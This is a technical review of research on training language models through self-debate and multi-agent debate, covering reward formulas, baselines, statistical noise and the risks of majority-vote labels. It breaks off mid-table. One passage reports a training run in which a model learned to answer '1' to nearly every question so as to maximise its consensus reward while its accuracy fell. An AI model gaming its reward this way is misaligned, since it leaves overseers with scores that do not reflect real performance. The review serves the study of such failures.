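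Use of the reasoning declined on 19 of the 40 tasks, and clarity declined on 17. On many of the tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, improved about as much. Both measures rose reliably on the tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, so the outcome seems to depend on whether a task requires reasoning. Competition maths probably requires more reasoning than many of these puzzles. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a better final answer comes with a better argument.

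One remedy is to supervise the individual steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison on maths word problems in which outcome-only training often produced "flaky" reasoning, while supervising the process substantially reduced errors in the steps. However, a person or another model has to judge those steps. Yu and colleagues found a less demanding option for their two measures. They added both to the reward, which improved the reasoning and kept accuracy about the same.

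Another option is to reward the model for correctly judging whether a solution is right. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the model judges a candidate solution, and software compares its verdict with a label from the answer key. Self-debate could do the same without new data, because the trainer already knows whether each solution in the pair is right. The model could then no longer earn its reward by just solving the problem and ignoring the pair, though it could still solve the problem again and compare answers. It could also give the right verdict for a bad reason. In the circle example, it might reject the 15 because of a step that was correct.

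### The settings

Liu and colleagues trained three models that had been pretrained but not further trained as chatbots: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B-Base and, in the revised paper, Qwen3-8B-Base. The main settings for the two smaller models were as follows.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Questions per generation step | 256 |
| First solutions per question | 8 |
| Questions used for debate per step | 128, chosen at random |
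| Second responses per debate | 4 for Qwen2.5-3B, 8 for Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Generation steps | 200 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, after a warm-up of 10 steps |

A generation step is one round of sampling, followed by several updates. In the baseline, each round samples eight solutions to each of 256 questions, and the trainer splits the resulting 2,048 responses into 16 batches of 128. With one update per batch, 200 steps make 3,200 updates.

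Debate adds up to 1,024 responses per step for Qwen3-4B-Base, an increase of up to 50%, and up to 512 for Qwen2.5-3B. Computing time doesn't necessarily increase in the same proportion, because both methods also spend time on questions that dynamic sampling then discards, and the model must read two full solutions before writing each debate response. The self-debate model also gets more updates than the baseline, so extra training could explain part of any difference between them. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained another version for only 125 steps.

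### Why the debate signal fades

Liu and colleagues tracked how many debate responses were useful for training and found that most of the debate training happened early. As the model improved, all the second responses got the same score in more and more debates. Those responses have an advantage of zero, so the trainer discards them.

The arithmetic makes this hard to avoid. If each second response has the same independent chance of being right, the chance that a whole group scores alike rises quickly with accuracy:

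| Chance that each response is right | All 4 score alike | All 8 score alike |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |

At 95% accuracy, about a third of debates with eight responses still provide a training signal, compared with fewer than a fifth of debates with four. The actual shares will differ because real questions vary in difficulty, but more responses per debate should make the signal last longer.

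First solutions to train on don't run out in the same way, because the trainer replaces every question whose solutions are all right or all wrong. Liu and colleagues don't do this for debates, which keeps the extra computation modest. At 95% accuracy, getting 128 useful debates per step would take about 380 attempts.

A fading signal means that debates on these training questions have become easy, not necessarily that the model has mastered debate. Filling 200 steps takes 51,200 questions, about three times as many as the dataset contains, so the model must see many of them repeatedly and may partly remember the answers. *DAPO* also reports that the final reward on training questions often correlated only weakly with accuracy on new ones.

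Calculating the advantage differently would let the model learn from debates that self-debate training discards. Pulici and colleagues compare a critic's reward with the average accuracy of the solutions it read, instead of with the other critics' rewards. Without their bonus for short answers, the advantage is 2 × (1 − accuracy) for a right critic and −2 × accuracy for a wrong one. If a third of the first solutions were right, every right critic would get +1.33, even if all the critics were right. But these updates would encourage all the right responses equally, including any that reached the answer through a bad argument.

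## Measuring whether the trained model debates better

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model with DAPO on the same questions, and one version also practised self-debate on frequency-based pairs. After one round of debate among five copies, the self-debate version averaged 61.6% across four maths benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for the other. The eight-point difference is large, but better debating doesn't explain all of it. The self-debate version also gives better first answers, and a group that starts from better answers will usually finish with better ones.

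### Better first answers and a better debate step

Accuracy after debate equals the accuracy of the first vote plus the debate gain, so an improvement in it splits into the same two parts. Of the 8B model's eight-point improvement, 2.5 points came from the first vote, which rose from 54.2% to 56.7%, and 5.5 came from the debate gain, which rose from −0.6 to 4.9.

The smaller models improved less:

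| Model | Training | First vote (%) | After debate (%) | Debate gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Baseline | 32.8 | 33.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate, random pairs | 33.6 | 35.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate, frequency-based pairs | 34.1 | 35.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Baseline | 52.8 | 52.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Self-debate, random pairs | 53.7 | 55.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Self-debate, frequency-based pairs | 54.2 | 57.7 | 3.5 |
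| Qwen3-8B-Base | Baseline | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Self-debate, frequency-based pairs | 56.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |

With frequency-based pairs, the 4B model improved by 4.8 points, with 1.4 from first answers and 3.4 from the debate step. The 3B model improved by 2.2 points, with 1.3 from first answers and 0.9 from the debate step, so better solving helped it more than better debating. Model size may not explain the 4B model's larger gain from self-debate, because the 3B model also belongs to an older family and practised with half as many responses per debate.

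Liu and colleagues used frequency-based pairs for most of their further tests because these did better overall. The 4B results support that choice, but on the 3B model, random pairs reached the same accuracy after debate and gained more from debate.

Practising debate did not generally make the models worse at working alone. With frequency-based pairs, the average accuracy of single answers rose from 30.8% to 32.3% for the 3B model and from 51.1% to 52.4% for the 4B model. Only the 4B model with random pairs declined, falling slightly from 51.1% to 50.6%.

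### Extra training, prompts and second attempts

Extra training doesn't explain the advantage. The 4B version that stopped after 125 steps of self-debate learned from at most 384,000 responses (up to 3,072 per step), while the baseline learned from about 410,000. The self-debate version's first vote scored 51.8%, slightly below the baseline's 52.8%. After debate, it scored 55.8% and the baseline scored 52.9%.

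This is probably the most convincing result in the paper. The 125-step model was no better at solving the problems on its own, so its lead after debate must have come from the debate step. The remaining 75 steps of the full run raised the first vote by another 2.4 points but didn't raise the debate gain (4.0 before, 3.5 after), which fits with the fading training signal.

Better instructions at test time don't explain the difference either. With the reflection and verification prompts, debate hurt the 4B baseline but improved the trained model by 1.5 and 3.7 points, respectively. When Liu and colleagues used prompts that gave each agent a role in the debate, the trained model scored 50.7% after three rounds, compared with 48.3% for the baseline.

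The advantage also held when the copies shared solutions in other ways. When each copy read only some of the others' solutions, self-debate training raised the debate gain from −1.8 to 1.7 for the 3B model and from 2.6 to 5.2 for the 4B model. The 4B model scored 58.6% in this setup, its best score in any of these tests. When a central agent combined the solutions, training raised the gain from 1.2 to 4.6 for the 3B model and from 2.9 to 5.5 for the 4B model. In longer debates, the trained model stayed ahead of the baseline in every round.

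Liu and colleagues do not test one rival explanation. Debate gives every agent a second attempt at the question, which might help even if the agent ignores its peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus*, using models without debate training. Ten copies of a model answered in three rounds and then voted. In one condition, the copies read each other's solutions. In another, each copy saw only its own previous answer and revised it. In a third, the copies read solutions to unrelated problems.

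On GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with unusually large numbers, copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% with debate, 61.0% when they revised alone, and 63.2% when they read about unrelated problems. A single first answer scored 25.6%, so comparing debate only with that baseline would have made it look very effective. Across three models and two benchmarks, debate never did significantly better than revising alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

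A second attempt alone can't explain Liu and colleagues' results, because their baseline also got one and gained almost nothing. But self-debate training gives the model a lot of practice at second attempts, so it might have learned to rework a problem whenever it sees an earlier solution, without using much of what the other agents wrote. Showing each trained copy only its own first answer would test this. If most of the gain remained, the training would still be useful, but the debate would be unnecessary.

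### Against a vote of the same size

Without a vote over ten answers, there is no exact equal-cost rival for a debate between five agents. The tests that Liu and colleagues ran with different group sizes do allow a close comparison on a smaller scale. Three agents that answer and revise once write six responses, which can be set beside votes over five and seven:

| Model and training | Vote over 5 (%) | Debate, 6 responses (%) | Vote over 7 (%) |
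|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, baseline | 32.8 | 31.6 | 32.9 |
| 3B, self-debate | 34.1 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| 4B, baseline | 52.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 4B, self-debate | 54.2 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The seven-response votes slightly understate how well voting works, because the shorter response limit for groups of that size cut some responses off. The baselines did worse with a six-response debate than with a five-response vote. After self-debate training, debate did about as well as voting, which is real progress, although these response counts leave out the compute used for reading.

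The shortened responses also show why debate gain can mislead on its own. With seven agents, the trained 4B model had a debate gain of 6.1 points, its highest with this form of debate. But its first vote had dropped to 51.0%, which left more errors for debate to correct. It finished at 57.1%, slightly below the 57.7% it reached with five agents.

Liu and colleagues also measured votes over 32 answers per question on three of the benchmarks (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025). On these three, the trained 4B model averaged 43.3% with a vote over five answers, 48.3% after debate and 51.5% with the vote over 32. A vote over ten would presumably score between 43.3% and 51.5%, which could be above or below debate. The vote over 32 was ahead of debate on AMC and AIME 2025, but debate was ahead on AIME 2024, with 36.0% against 34.4%.

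The two sets of evaluation software differ enough to matter. On AMC, the trained 4B model's single answers averaged 74.2% in one, while a vote over five of its answers scored 72.5% in the other. Voting should normally raise the score, so the gap probably comes from the prompts or the answer extraction. A vote over ten answers in the debate software would take little compute and would be the most useful result to add to the paper.

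### How much could be luck

Three of the four benchmarks are small. AMC 2023 has 40 problems and each AIME set has 30, while MATH500 has 500. Liu and colleagues weight all four equally, so the 100 AMC and AIME problems determine three quarters of the average. On AIME 2024, the 4B model's accuracy after debate rose from 28.3% to 36.0%, a gain of just over two problems.

Scores on such sets vary widely between runs of the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Liu and colleagues averaged five, and some of their entries may rest on fewer, since the average of five runs on 30 problems must be a multiple of about 0.67 points and 28.3% is not. The *Phi-4-reasoning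 Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can differ on AIME 2025.

A rough calculation shows which improvements this kind of noise could explain. Suppose scores on each of the three small benchmarks have a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run. This is the low end of the range, which seems reasonable because votes vary less than single answers. With five runs per model, the difference between two models' overall averages then has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 8B and 4B models' improvements of 8.0 and 4.8 points are far larger than that, but the 3B model's improvement of 2.2 points is not. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the standard error would be 2.7 points and only the 8B result would be clear.

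Training also adds randomness, because the order of the questions and the sampled solutions differ between runs. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, treats a two-point accuracy gain from one training run as indefensible, which would rule out relying on the 3B result alone. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) repeated a different kind of training five times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the results varied between runs by about as much as the gains being measured.

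Some evidence also suggests that DAPO is fairly stable. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) used it to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model three times and got average scores between 84.2% and 84.8% across 14 benchmarks. However, luck on individual problems matters much less in an average over that many benchmarks than it does here.

A lucky training run could therefore plausibly explain a two-point difference, but probably not an eight-point one. With frequency-based pairs, the 3B and 4B models both beat their baselines after debate on all four benchmarks, which is some evidence against luck. The tests with other prompts and reading arrangements add less evidence than they seem to, because they reuse the same trained models, and a model from a lucky run would look good in all of them.

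### Whether the arguments improved

Liu and colleagues counted changed answers in the 4B model to see what individual agents did with the solutions they read, which accuracy after a vote doesn't show. In the baseline, 5.3% of answers went from wrong to right during the debate and 3.3% went from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.0 points. After self-debate training, 9.4% went from wrong to right and 2.2% from right to wrong, a net gain of 7.2 points. Most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers, and the rest came from abandoning fewer right ones.

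Liu and colleagues confusingly use δ both for net corrections and for the critique advantage in their theorem. In the theorem, an agent's belief in the correct answer changes by δ ÷ (S + C) on average, where S measures how much evidence it already holds and C how much it adds in the round. Net corrections estimate that whole fraction rather than δ alone. A change of 0.072 could mean a δ of 0.72 with S + C equal to 10, or a δ of 7.2 with S + C equal to 100.

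So the rise from 2.0 to 7.2 doesn't mean that the critique advantage more than tripled. Training could also have made the model change its answer more readily, which would lower S and produce more net corrections from the same δ. Within the theory, positive net corrections imply a positive δ, but they are a poor guide to its size. And δ covers every influence on an agent except the headcount, so it counts an agent that solves the problem again from scratch the same as one that finds the flaw in a peer's solution.

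To look at critique more directly, Liu and colleagues asked the 4B models to identify the main disagreement, criticise the competing reasoning step by step, decide whether to keep their answer, and write a revised solution. A language model then graded the results:

| What the grader looked for (maximum score) | Baseline | Self-debate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the actual disagreement (2) | 1.02 | 1.11 |
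| Criticism is correct (3) | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Criticism points to specific steps (2) | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Engages with peers and revises sensibly (2) | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Total (9) | 3.17 | 3.74 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from specificity and engagement. The critiques became more concrete but not much more accurate, and a correctness score of 0.88 out of 3 is still poor. On AIME 2024, net corrections tripled from 3.3 to 10.0 points, while the correctness of the criticism rose only from 0.46 to 0.47. The agents may have corrected more answers by recognising the better solution without being able to say what was wrong with the other one, or by solving the problem again.

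This test also favours the trained model, because the test's instructions closely resemble the prompt the model practised on during self-debate. The baseline had no such practice, so some of the gain in specificity could just come from familiarity with the format. The grader may also be unreliable, since judging a critique of an AIME solution requires following the maths.

### Debating with different models

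Training against copies of itself should prepare a model to debate other agents, but most of these tests put it in a room with more copies of itself. Groups that mix different models are a more direct test. Liu and colleagues tried four such groups of five agents:

| Group | First vote (%) | After debate (%) | Debate gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 4B and two 3B, all baseline | 49.9 | 52.4 | 2.5 |
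| Three 4B and two 3B, all self-debate | 50.4 | 55.4 | 5.0 |
| Three 4B and two 3B, self-debate with both kinds of pairs | 49.8 | 54.7 | 4.9 |
| Three 4B self-debate and two 4B baseline | 54.0 | 56.9 | 2.9 |

The fair comparison is between the all-baseline group and the self-debate-trained groups with the same model sizes. They start out about equally good, with first votes within a point of each other. Self-debate training with frequency-based pairs doubled the debate gain from 2.5 to 5.0 points, and training with both kinds of pairs did almost as well.

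Liu and colleagues compare the highest score, 56.9%, with 52.4% for the all-baseline group. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the strength of the partners, because the group that scored 56.9% has five 4B models, while the all-baseline group has two 3B models, which are much weaker at maths. A better comparison is with the group of five 4B baselines, which scored 52.9% after debate. Replacing three of those five agents with trained ones added 4.0 points, and replacing all five added 4.8. If this holds up, a group can get most of the benefit of training when only some of its members are trained.

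Even in the fair comparison, the trained group's lead comes from a few problems. After debate, the all-baseline group and the group trained only on frequency-based pairs both scored 78.3% on AMC. The trained group was 1.6 points ahead on MATH500, and the rest of its lead was about one extra problem on AIME 2024 and two on AIME 2025.

The debate gain is also harder to interpret in a mixed group. The 3B models can improve by copying the 4B models, which takes no skill at critique beyond noticing who tends to be right. This may be why the all-baseline mixed group gained 2.5 points from debate, while five 4B baselines gained only 0.1. The partners were all Qwen models trained on the same maths questions, so the tests don't show how the trained model would handle an agent from another developer or one that argues in bad faith.

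### Where debate still lowers accuracy

MATH500 is the easiest of the four benchmarks, and debate makes the 4B model worse at it. The baseline's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.1% with debate. Self-debate training made the drop smaller. The model trained with frequency-based pairs fell from 87.0% to 85.9%.

The trained model's individual agents made net corrections of 1.2 points on MATH500, but the group's vote got 1.1 points worse. Both can happen because reading the same solutions makes the agents' errors more alike, which can lower the vote's accuracy more than a small improvement in each agent raises it. Bertalanič and Fortuna saw a similar pattern in one of their models, whose agents fixed more answers than they made wrong but still did worse as a team than agents revising alone.

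Liu and colleagues blame long wrong solutions. At the start of the debate, wrong responses averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227, so one wrong solution could take up as much of an agent's reading as three right ones. They suspect the model often recalls the answers to these easy problems from pretraining and writes short solutions, which long wrong ones crowd out. By the fourth round the gap had narrowed, with wrong responses averaging 5,826 tokens and right ones 3,412.

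The lengths alone don't prove this explanation, because harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. But the tests that varied which solutions each agent read fit it well. When each agent read only some of the others' solutions, the baseline's loss on MATH500 shrank from 3.8 points to 0.6, and the trained model's from 1.1 to 0.1. A direct test would shorten the wrong solutions, or replace every solution with a summary of equal length, and check whether the losses disappear.

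Outside maths, the debate step contributes little. Liu and colleagues tested the maths-trained models on two sets of common-sense questions, a set of medical questions, and HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. With frequency-based pairs, average accuracy after debate was 73.8%, compared with 70.7% for the baseline. Of those 3.1 points, 1.7 came from better first answers, nearly all of them on HH-RLHF. The other 1.4 came from the debate step, mainly because debating no longer lowered accuracy. It had cut the baseline's accuracy by 1.2 points but raised the trained model's by 0.2. With random pairs, the gain from debating was slightly larger, at 0.5 points.

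On summaries of news articles, self-debate training hardly helped. Liu and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Over two rounds of debate, the baseline's score fell from 35.8 to 32.8, and the score of the model with frequency-based pairs fell from 36.0 to 32.9. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, but these scores give no sign that practice on maths problems taught the models to improve each other's summaries.

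The experiments also do not show whether self-debate would help a much stronger model. Liu and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are far smaller than frontier models and get most AIME problems wrong. A frontier model makes few mistakes on these benchmarks, so both the training and the test would need harder questions to produce disagreements worth debating.

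## Training without an answer key, or with separate roles

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning needs a correct answer for every training question. Without one, a trainer can reward copies of a model for agreeing with each other, or let the model practise on games whose rules supply the score. Trainers can also teach some agents to solve problems and others to criticise.

### Using agreement as the reward

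*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. Three copies of a model each answer a question, read one another's solutions and answer again. The most common answer in the second round becomes the label. Training then favours the responses that ended with that answer over those that didn't.

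They tried four training methods. The simplest trains the model to imitate the majority responses. Another uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The other two, DPO and KTO, are forms of preference tuning. DPO compares a majority response with a minority one, while KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each response. The training prompts include the other copies' solutions, so the model practises answering after reading them.

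The label applies to a whole response, although the copies agreed only on the final answer. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) found in tests on medical questions that debate could reduce the contradictions between agents while making their reasoning less similar. The majority responses may therefore contain both good and bad arguments for the same answer.

### When the majority is wrong

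Suppose seven copies answer the circle question, whose correct answer is 19. Five of them forget to add the same 64 and answer 15, and two answer 19. With the usual advantage formula, the two possible sources of reward give opposite results:

| Responses | Advantage with the answer key | Advantage with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Five that answer 15 | −0.63 | +0.63 |
| Two that answer 19 | +1.58 | −1.58 |

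The update now pushes the model most strongly away from the two correct solutions. If it works as intended, the next vote on this question is more likely to be six to one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes eventually drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Asking more copies wouldn't help. If the model gives the wrong answer, 15, with probability 5/7 and the correct answer, 19, otherwise, a vote of seven picks 15 about 89% of the time, and a vote of 31 picks it 99.4% of the time. If the probabilities were reversed, the larger vote would cut the error rate from 11% to 0.6%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of wrong labels. Either the model's most likely answer is wrong, or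 an unlucky sample gives a less likely answer the majority. Taking more samples reduces only the second kind of error.

Debating before the vote helps if the two copies with the right answer persuade the others, but those two might give in instead. If all seven ended up at 15, preference tuning with DPO would learn nothing from the question, because there would be no minority response to compare with the rest. Reinforcement learning could still make the model worse, because it would reward any new response with the answer 15.

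### How often shared errors do harm

Training on a wrong label often does little damage. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base using majority votes over independent answers as labels. The majority was wrong on 76 (30%) of the 256 questions in the first batch, but they calculated that the update from the whole batch would make correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

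This is possible because all the questions update the same weights. In the models measured, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from training on that question. Wrong labels on different questions mostly pushed the weights in unrelated directions and cancelled out, while the useful parts of the updates shared a direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation by corrupting correct labels. When they flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. They then flipped the same fraction by a shared rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. This changed the direction so much that the update was useless as a substitute for the original. So an error that five copies share on one circle question may do little harm, but if a model forgets the same term whenever it completes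 a square, training could make it forget the term more often.

Their result also concerns individual updates, and small differences can accumulate over a full training run. The model trained on correct answers still ended with higher majority-vote accuracy on new questions.

At the other extreme, training can fail completely. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base, rewarded for matching the majority answer, learned to answer "1" to almost every question. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

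These studies do not establish how often whole training runs go wrong, but the risk seems to grow with question difficulty. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions on which the majority answer was wrong rose sharply on harder benchmarks. This is a problem because trainers are least likely to have answers to hard questions.

Samanta and colleagues provide the best figures on labels that come from debate. They checked 2,226 responses and found that 68.0% of the majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of the minority ones, so about a third of the responses favoured by training on these labels would be wrong. They collect the labels before each round of training instead of taking a new vote after every update, which gives some protection against a runaway loop.

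One defence, proposed in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to give a positive label only when the leading answer has a large share of the vote and a clear lead over the runner-up. The usual formula gives the leading answer a large advantage even when it has few votes. If two of eight responses agree and the other six are all different, those two each get an advantage of +1.73. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead make the updates more cautious when the vote is split, and their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 tests.

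Neither defence helps much against the five copies that answer 15. A five-to-two vote for a shared mistake looks the same as one for the correct answer, and Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that telling them apart generally requires outside information. For example, a small set of questions with known answers would at least show whether accuracy was falling as agreement rose.

### The baselines behind the reported gains

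The abstract of the Consensus Alignment paper gives three large gains, which measure different things:

| Reported gain (points) | Model | Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, +26.87 | Llama 8B | Accuracy of the vote after debate | 32.80 | 59.67 |
| MathQA, +21.51 | Llama 8B | Accuracy of single answers | 29.67 | 51.18 |
| GSM8K, +27.6 | Qwen 2B | Agreement among sampled answers | 26.4 | 54.0 |

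The GSM8K figure is not a gain in accuracy, although accuracy rose by a similar amount in that test. The MATH figure compares debate after training with debate before training, so it includes any improvement in the first answers. That improvement was large for the 8B model, whose single-answer accuracy on MATH rose from 22.9% to 46.0%. Gains also varied between models, and the best version of the method improved debate on MATH by only 5.5 points for Phi 4B.

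To save computing power, Samanta and colleagues also limited each response to 256 tokens and stored the models' weights at reduced precision, which severely handicapped the untrained models. When they removed both restrictions, the untrained Qwen model's accuracy on MATH rose from 11.6% to 48.2%, and the gain from training shrank from 15.2 points to 6.2. On GSM8K, the gain fell only from 26.8 points to 24.7.

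A 3B Llama model trained on all three datasets shows the same problem. With the 256-token limit, training raised its accuracy by 21.2 points on MATH and 10.8 on GSM8K. With a 512-token limit, it gained 6.4 points on MATH and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. Samanta and colleagues attribute nearly all of this model's gain on MATH to better reasoning rather than to finishing more answers. That is hard to reconcile with the effect of doubling the limit without any training, which raised its accuracy from 32.0% to 60.8%. The gain seems to come at least partly from learning to be brief, which is useful but is a different skill from debating.

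The method compares well with training on correct answers. With DPO, the 8B model's debates on MATH scored 60.8% after training on majority labels and 61.8% after training on the answer key. On GSM8K, majority labels did slightly better, at 83.0% versus 81.6%. However, some of the answer-key runs were weak baselines. With KTO, training on correct labels cut the 3B model's debate accuracy on MATH from 37.8% to 15.8%, which suggests something went wrong in training.

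The best evidence for using debate comes from a comparison with ordinary voting. Samanta and colleagues used DPO to train one version of the 8B model on labels from a vote over the first answers, and another on labels from the debate. Single-answer accuracy on MATH rose from 36.0% to 39.7% with the vote labels and to 53.1% with the debate labels. The debate-trained version did better in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

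Better labels may not be the whole reason, because the debate version also trained on different responses, with the peers' solutions in the prompt. Leaving those solutions out reduced the final debate's accuracy in six of eight tests. On MATH, for example, the 8B model scored 57.2% without them and 60.8% with them. This supports the idea that a model needs practice reading other solutions, even when nobody can tell it which are right.

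### Folding the debate into one model

A trained debater still has to debate every new question, which takes several responses. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses debate only to train a single model, which then answers alone.

Their agents first answer independently. If they disagree, each agent must say why its own answer might be wrong, criticise two of its peers' solutions, and add at least one new step of reasoning if it changes its answer. The debate ends when everyone agrees or after five rounds, when a vote decides. The model then trains by reinforcement learning with this reward:

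reward = 2 × (1 if the answer matches the consensus, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (1 if the format is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × e^(−length ÷ 120)

A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it matches the consensus and 0.68 if it doesn't. If the consensus on the circle question were 15, a correct solution of that length would earn 0.68.

Srivastava and colleagues trained six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, the trained models were on average 8.92 points more accurate than the originals. A single trained model also scored an average of 2.38 points higher than three untrained agents debating, and it took less compute to run. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. On GSM8K, for example, the 7B Qwen model's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.3%.

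The debates may explain only part of the improvement. When Srivastava and colleagues trained three of the models only on questions that had led to at least one round of critique, accuracy on GSM-Plus averaged 4.4 points lower than when they also included questions on which the agents had agreed immediately. Answers that needed no debate were therefore useful for training, although the larger set also had more examples, so the comparison doesn't show that debate was unhelpful.

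When Srivastava and colleagues ran a second round of training, the larger models gained at most 0.8 points and more often lost some accuracy, while the 1.5B model lost 2.8 of the 13.9 points it had gained on GSM-Plus. For Samanta and colleagues, extra rounds brought small further gains, typically one to three points. Reinforcement learning worked better than DPO for Srivastava and colleagues, but preference tuning usually worked better for Samanta and colleagues. The two studies' models, limits and rewards differ too much to show which method is better.

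Before training, Srivastava and colleagues turn each debate into a short explanation. They keep a step if at least two agents gave it or if it introduces algebra that was missing from the previous round, and they leave out the agents' exchange. However, the reward has no term for matching this explanation, so it does not directly encourage the model to reproduce the steps they kept.

*Latent Agents* (2026) also distils debate into a single model, which uses up to 93% fewer tokens than a full debate.

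The single model's response no longer includes a record of the disagreement. A reader can still check its steps, but can't see whether any agent would have objected, what the objection was, or why a minority gave in. Logs of the training debates don't help with a new question, because no debate takes place. This may be a good tradeoff if the aim is only to get accurate answers with little compute, but not if a person or another model needs the objections to judge whether the answer is right.

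### Training separate solvers and critics

In MADA-RL, Pulici and colleagues use an answer key to train three "generators" to solve problems and three "critics" to read the generators' solutions and give better answers. All six start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Each gets its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The three agents in each role train on separate sets of 7,500 problems, which should encourage them to make different mistakes.

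The generators train in the usual way. The critics train with the advantage described earlier, which Pulici and colleagues call counterfactual because it compares a critic with what the generators achieved without it. With the length bonus included, it is:

critic's advantage = 2 × (correct − generator accuracy) + length bonus

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and generator accuracy is the share of generators that solved this particular question. The length bonus ranges from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest, but a wrong answer can't earn a positive bonus. Leaving out the length bonus, the possible advantages are:

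| Generators that were right | Advantage of a right critic | Advantage of a wrong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 of 3 | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2.00 |

The formula scores a critic by how much it improves on the generators' answers. A critic that correctly answers a question that no generator solved gets the full +2. One that repeats an answer all three generators already had gets nothing, or a small bonus or penalty for its length. One that replaces a unanimous correct answer with a wrong one loses 2 points.

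But the difference between a right and a wrong critic is 2 points in every row. Subtracting the same number from the score of every response to a question doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the responses' probabilities must still add up to 1 and the shared push up or down cancels out on average. So the formula doesn't give critics a stronger incentive to be right when the generators are wrong. It should mainly affect how noisy the updates are, which Pulici and colleagues say they haven't analysed.

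The results fit this reading. The trained team averaged 41.9% across five maths benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when the critics were trained with the standard advantage, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.095). The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model tested, but the untrained model did so on 18.5% in the same role.

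Training as a whole had a clearer effect. Six copies of the original model, arranged in the same roles, scored 39.9%, and the full method scored 2.0 points higher. Training raised the average accuracy of the first answers by only 0.6 points, from 36.1% to 36.7%, so the other 1.4 points came from the critics' step. The largest improvement came from the debate step. After reading the generators' solutions, the trained critics scored 5.2 points higher than the generators, compared with a 3.8-point gain for the untrained model. All these figures are averages over individual agents, so they don't show whether the debate would beat a vote over the first answers.

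It is less clear that the added complexity is worthwhile. DeepScaleR, a version of the same small model trained on far more data without debate, scored 44.3% when copies of it filled all six roles. The MADA-RL agents together generate about 33,800 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the system with voting on the same token budget. They also didn't test one model trained to do both jobs, which would show whether separate roles help.

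### Practising on games

Games offer another way to train without an answer key, because the rules determine who wins. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The paper then tested, without further training, whether the model worked better with other agents on maths and science questions.

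The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so comparing both players with one average would reward a model for going first. Yuan and colleagues compare each player only with others who had the same place in the turn order. They also score each turn by the rewards that come after it, so an earlier mistake doesn't lower the score of a good move.

They tested the model in two kinds of team. One was a competitive debate system with assigned sides and a judge. The other used AutoGen, a framework in which agents cooperate through conversation. The version that had trained on all three games improved in both:

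| Setting | Original model (%) | After training on games (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
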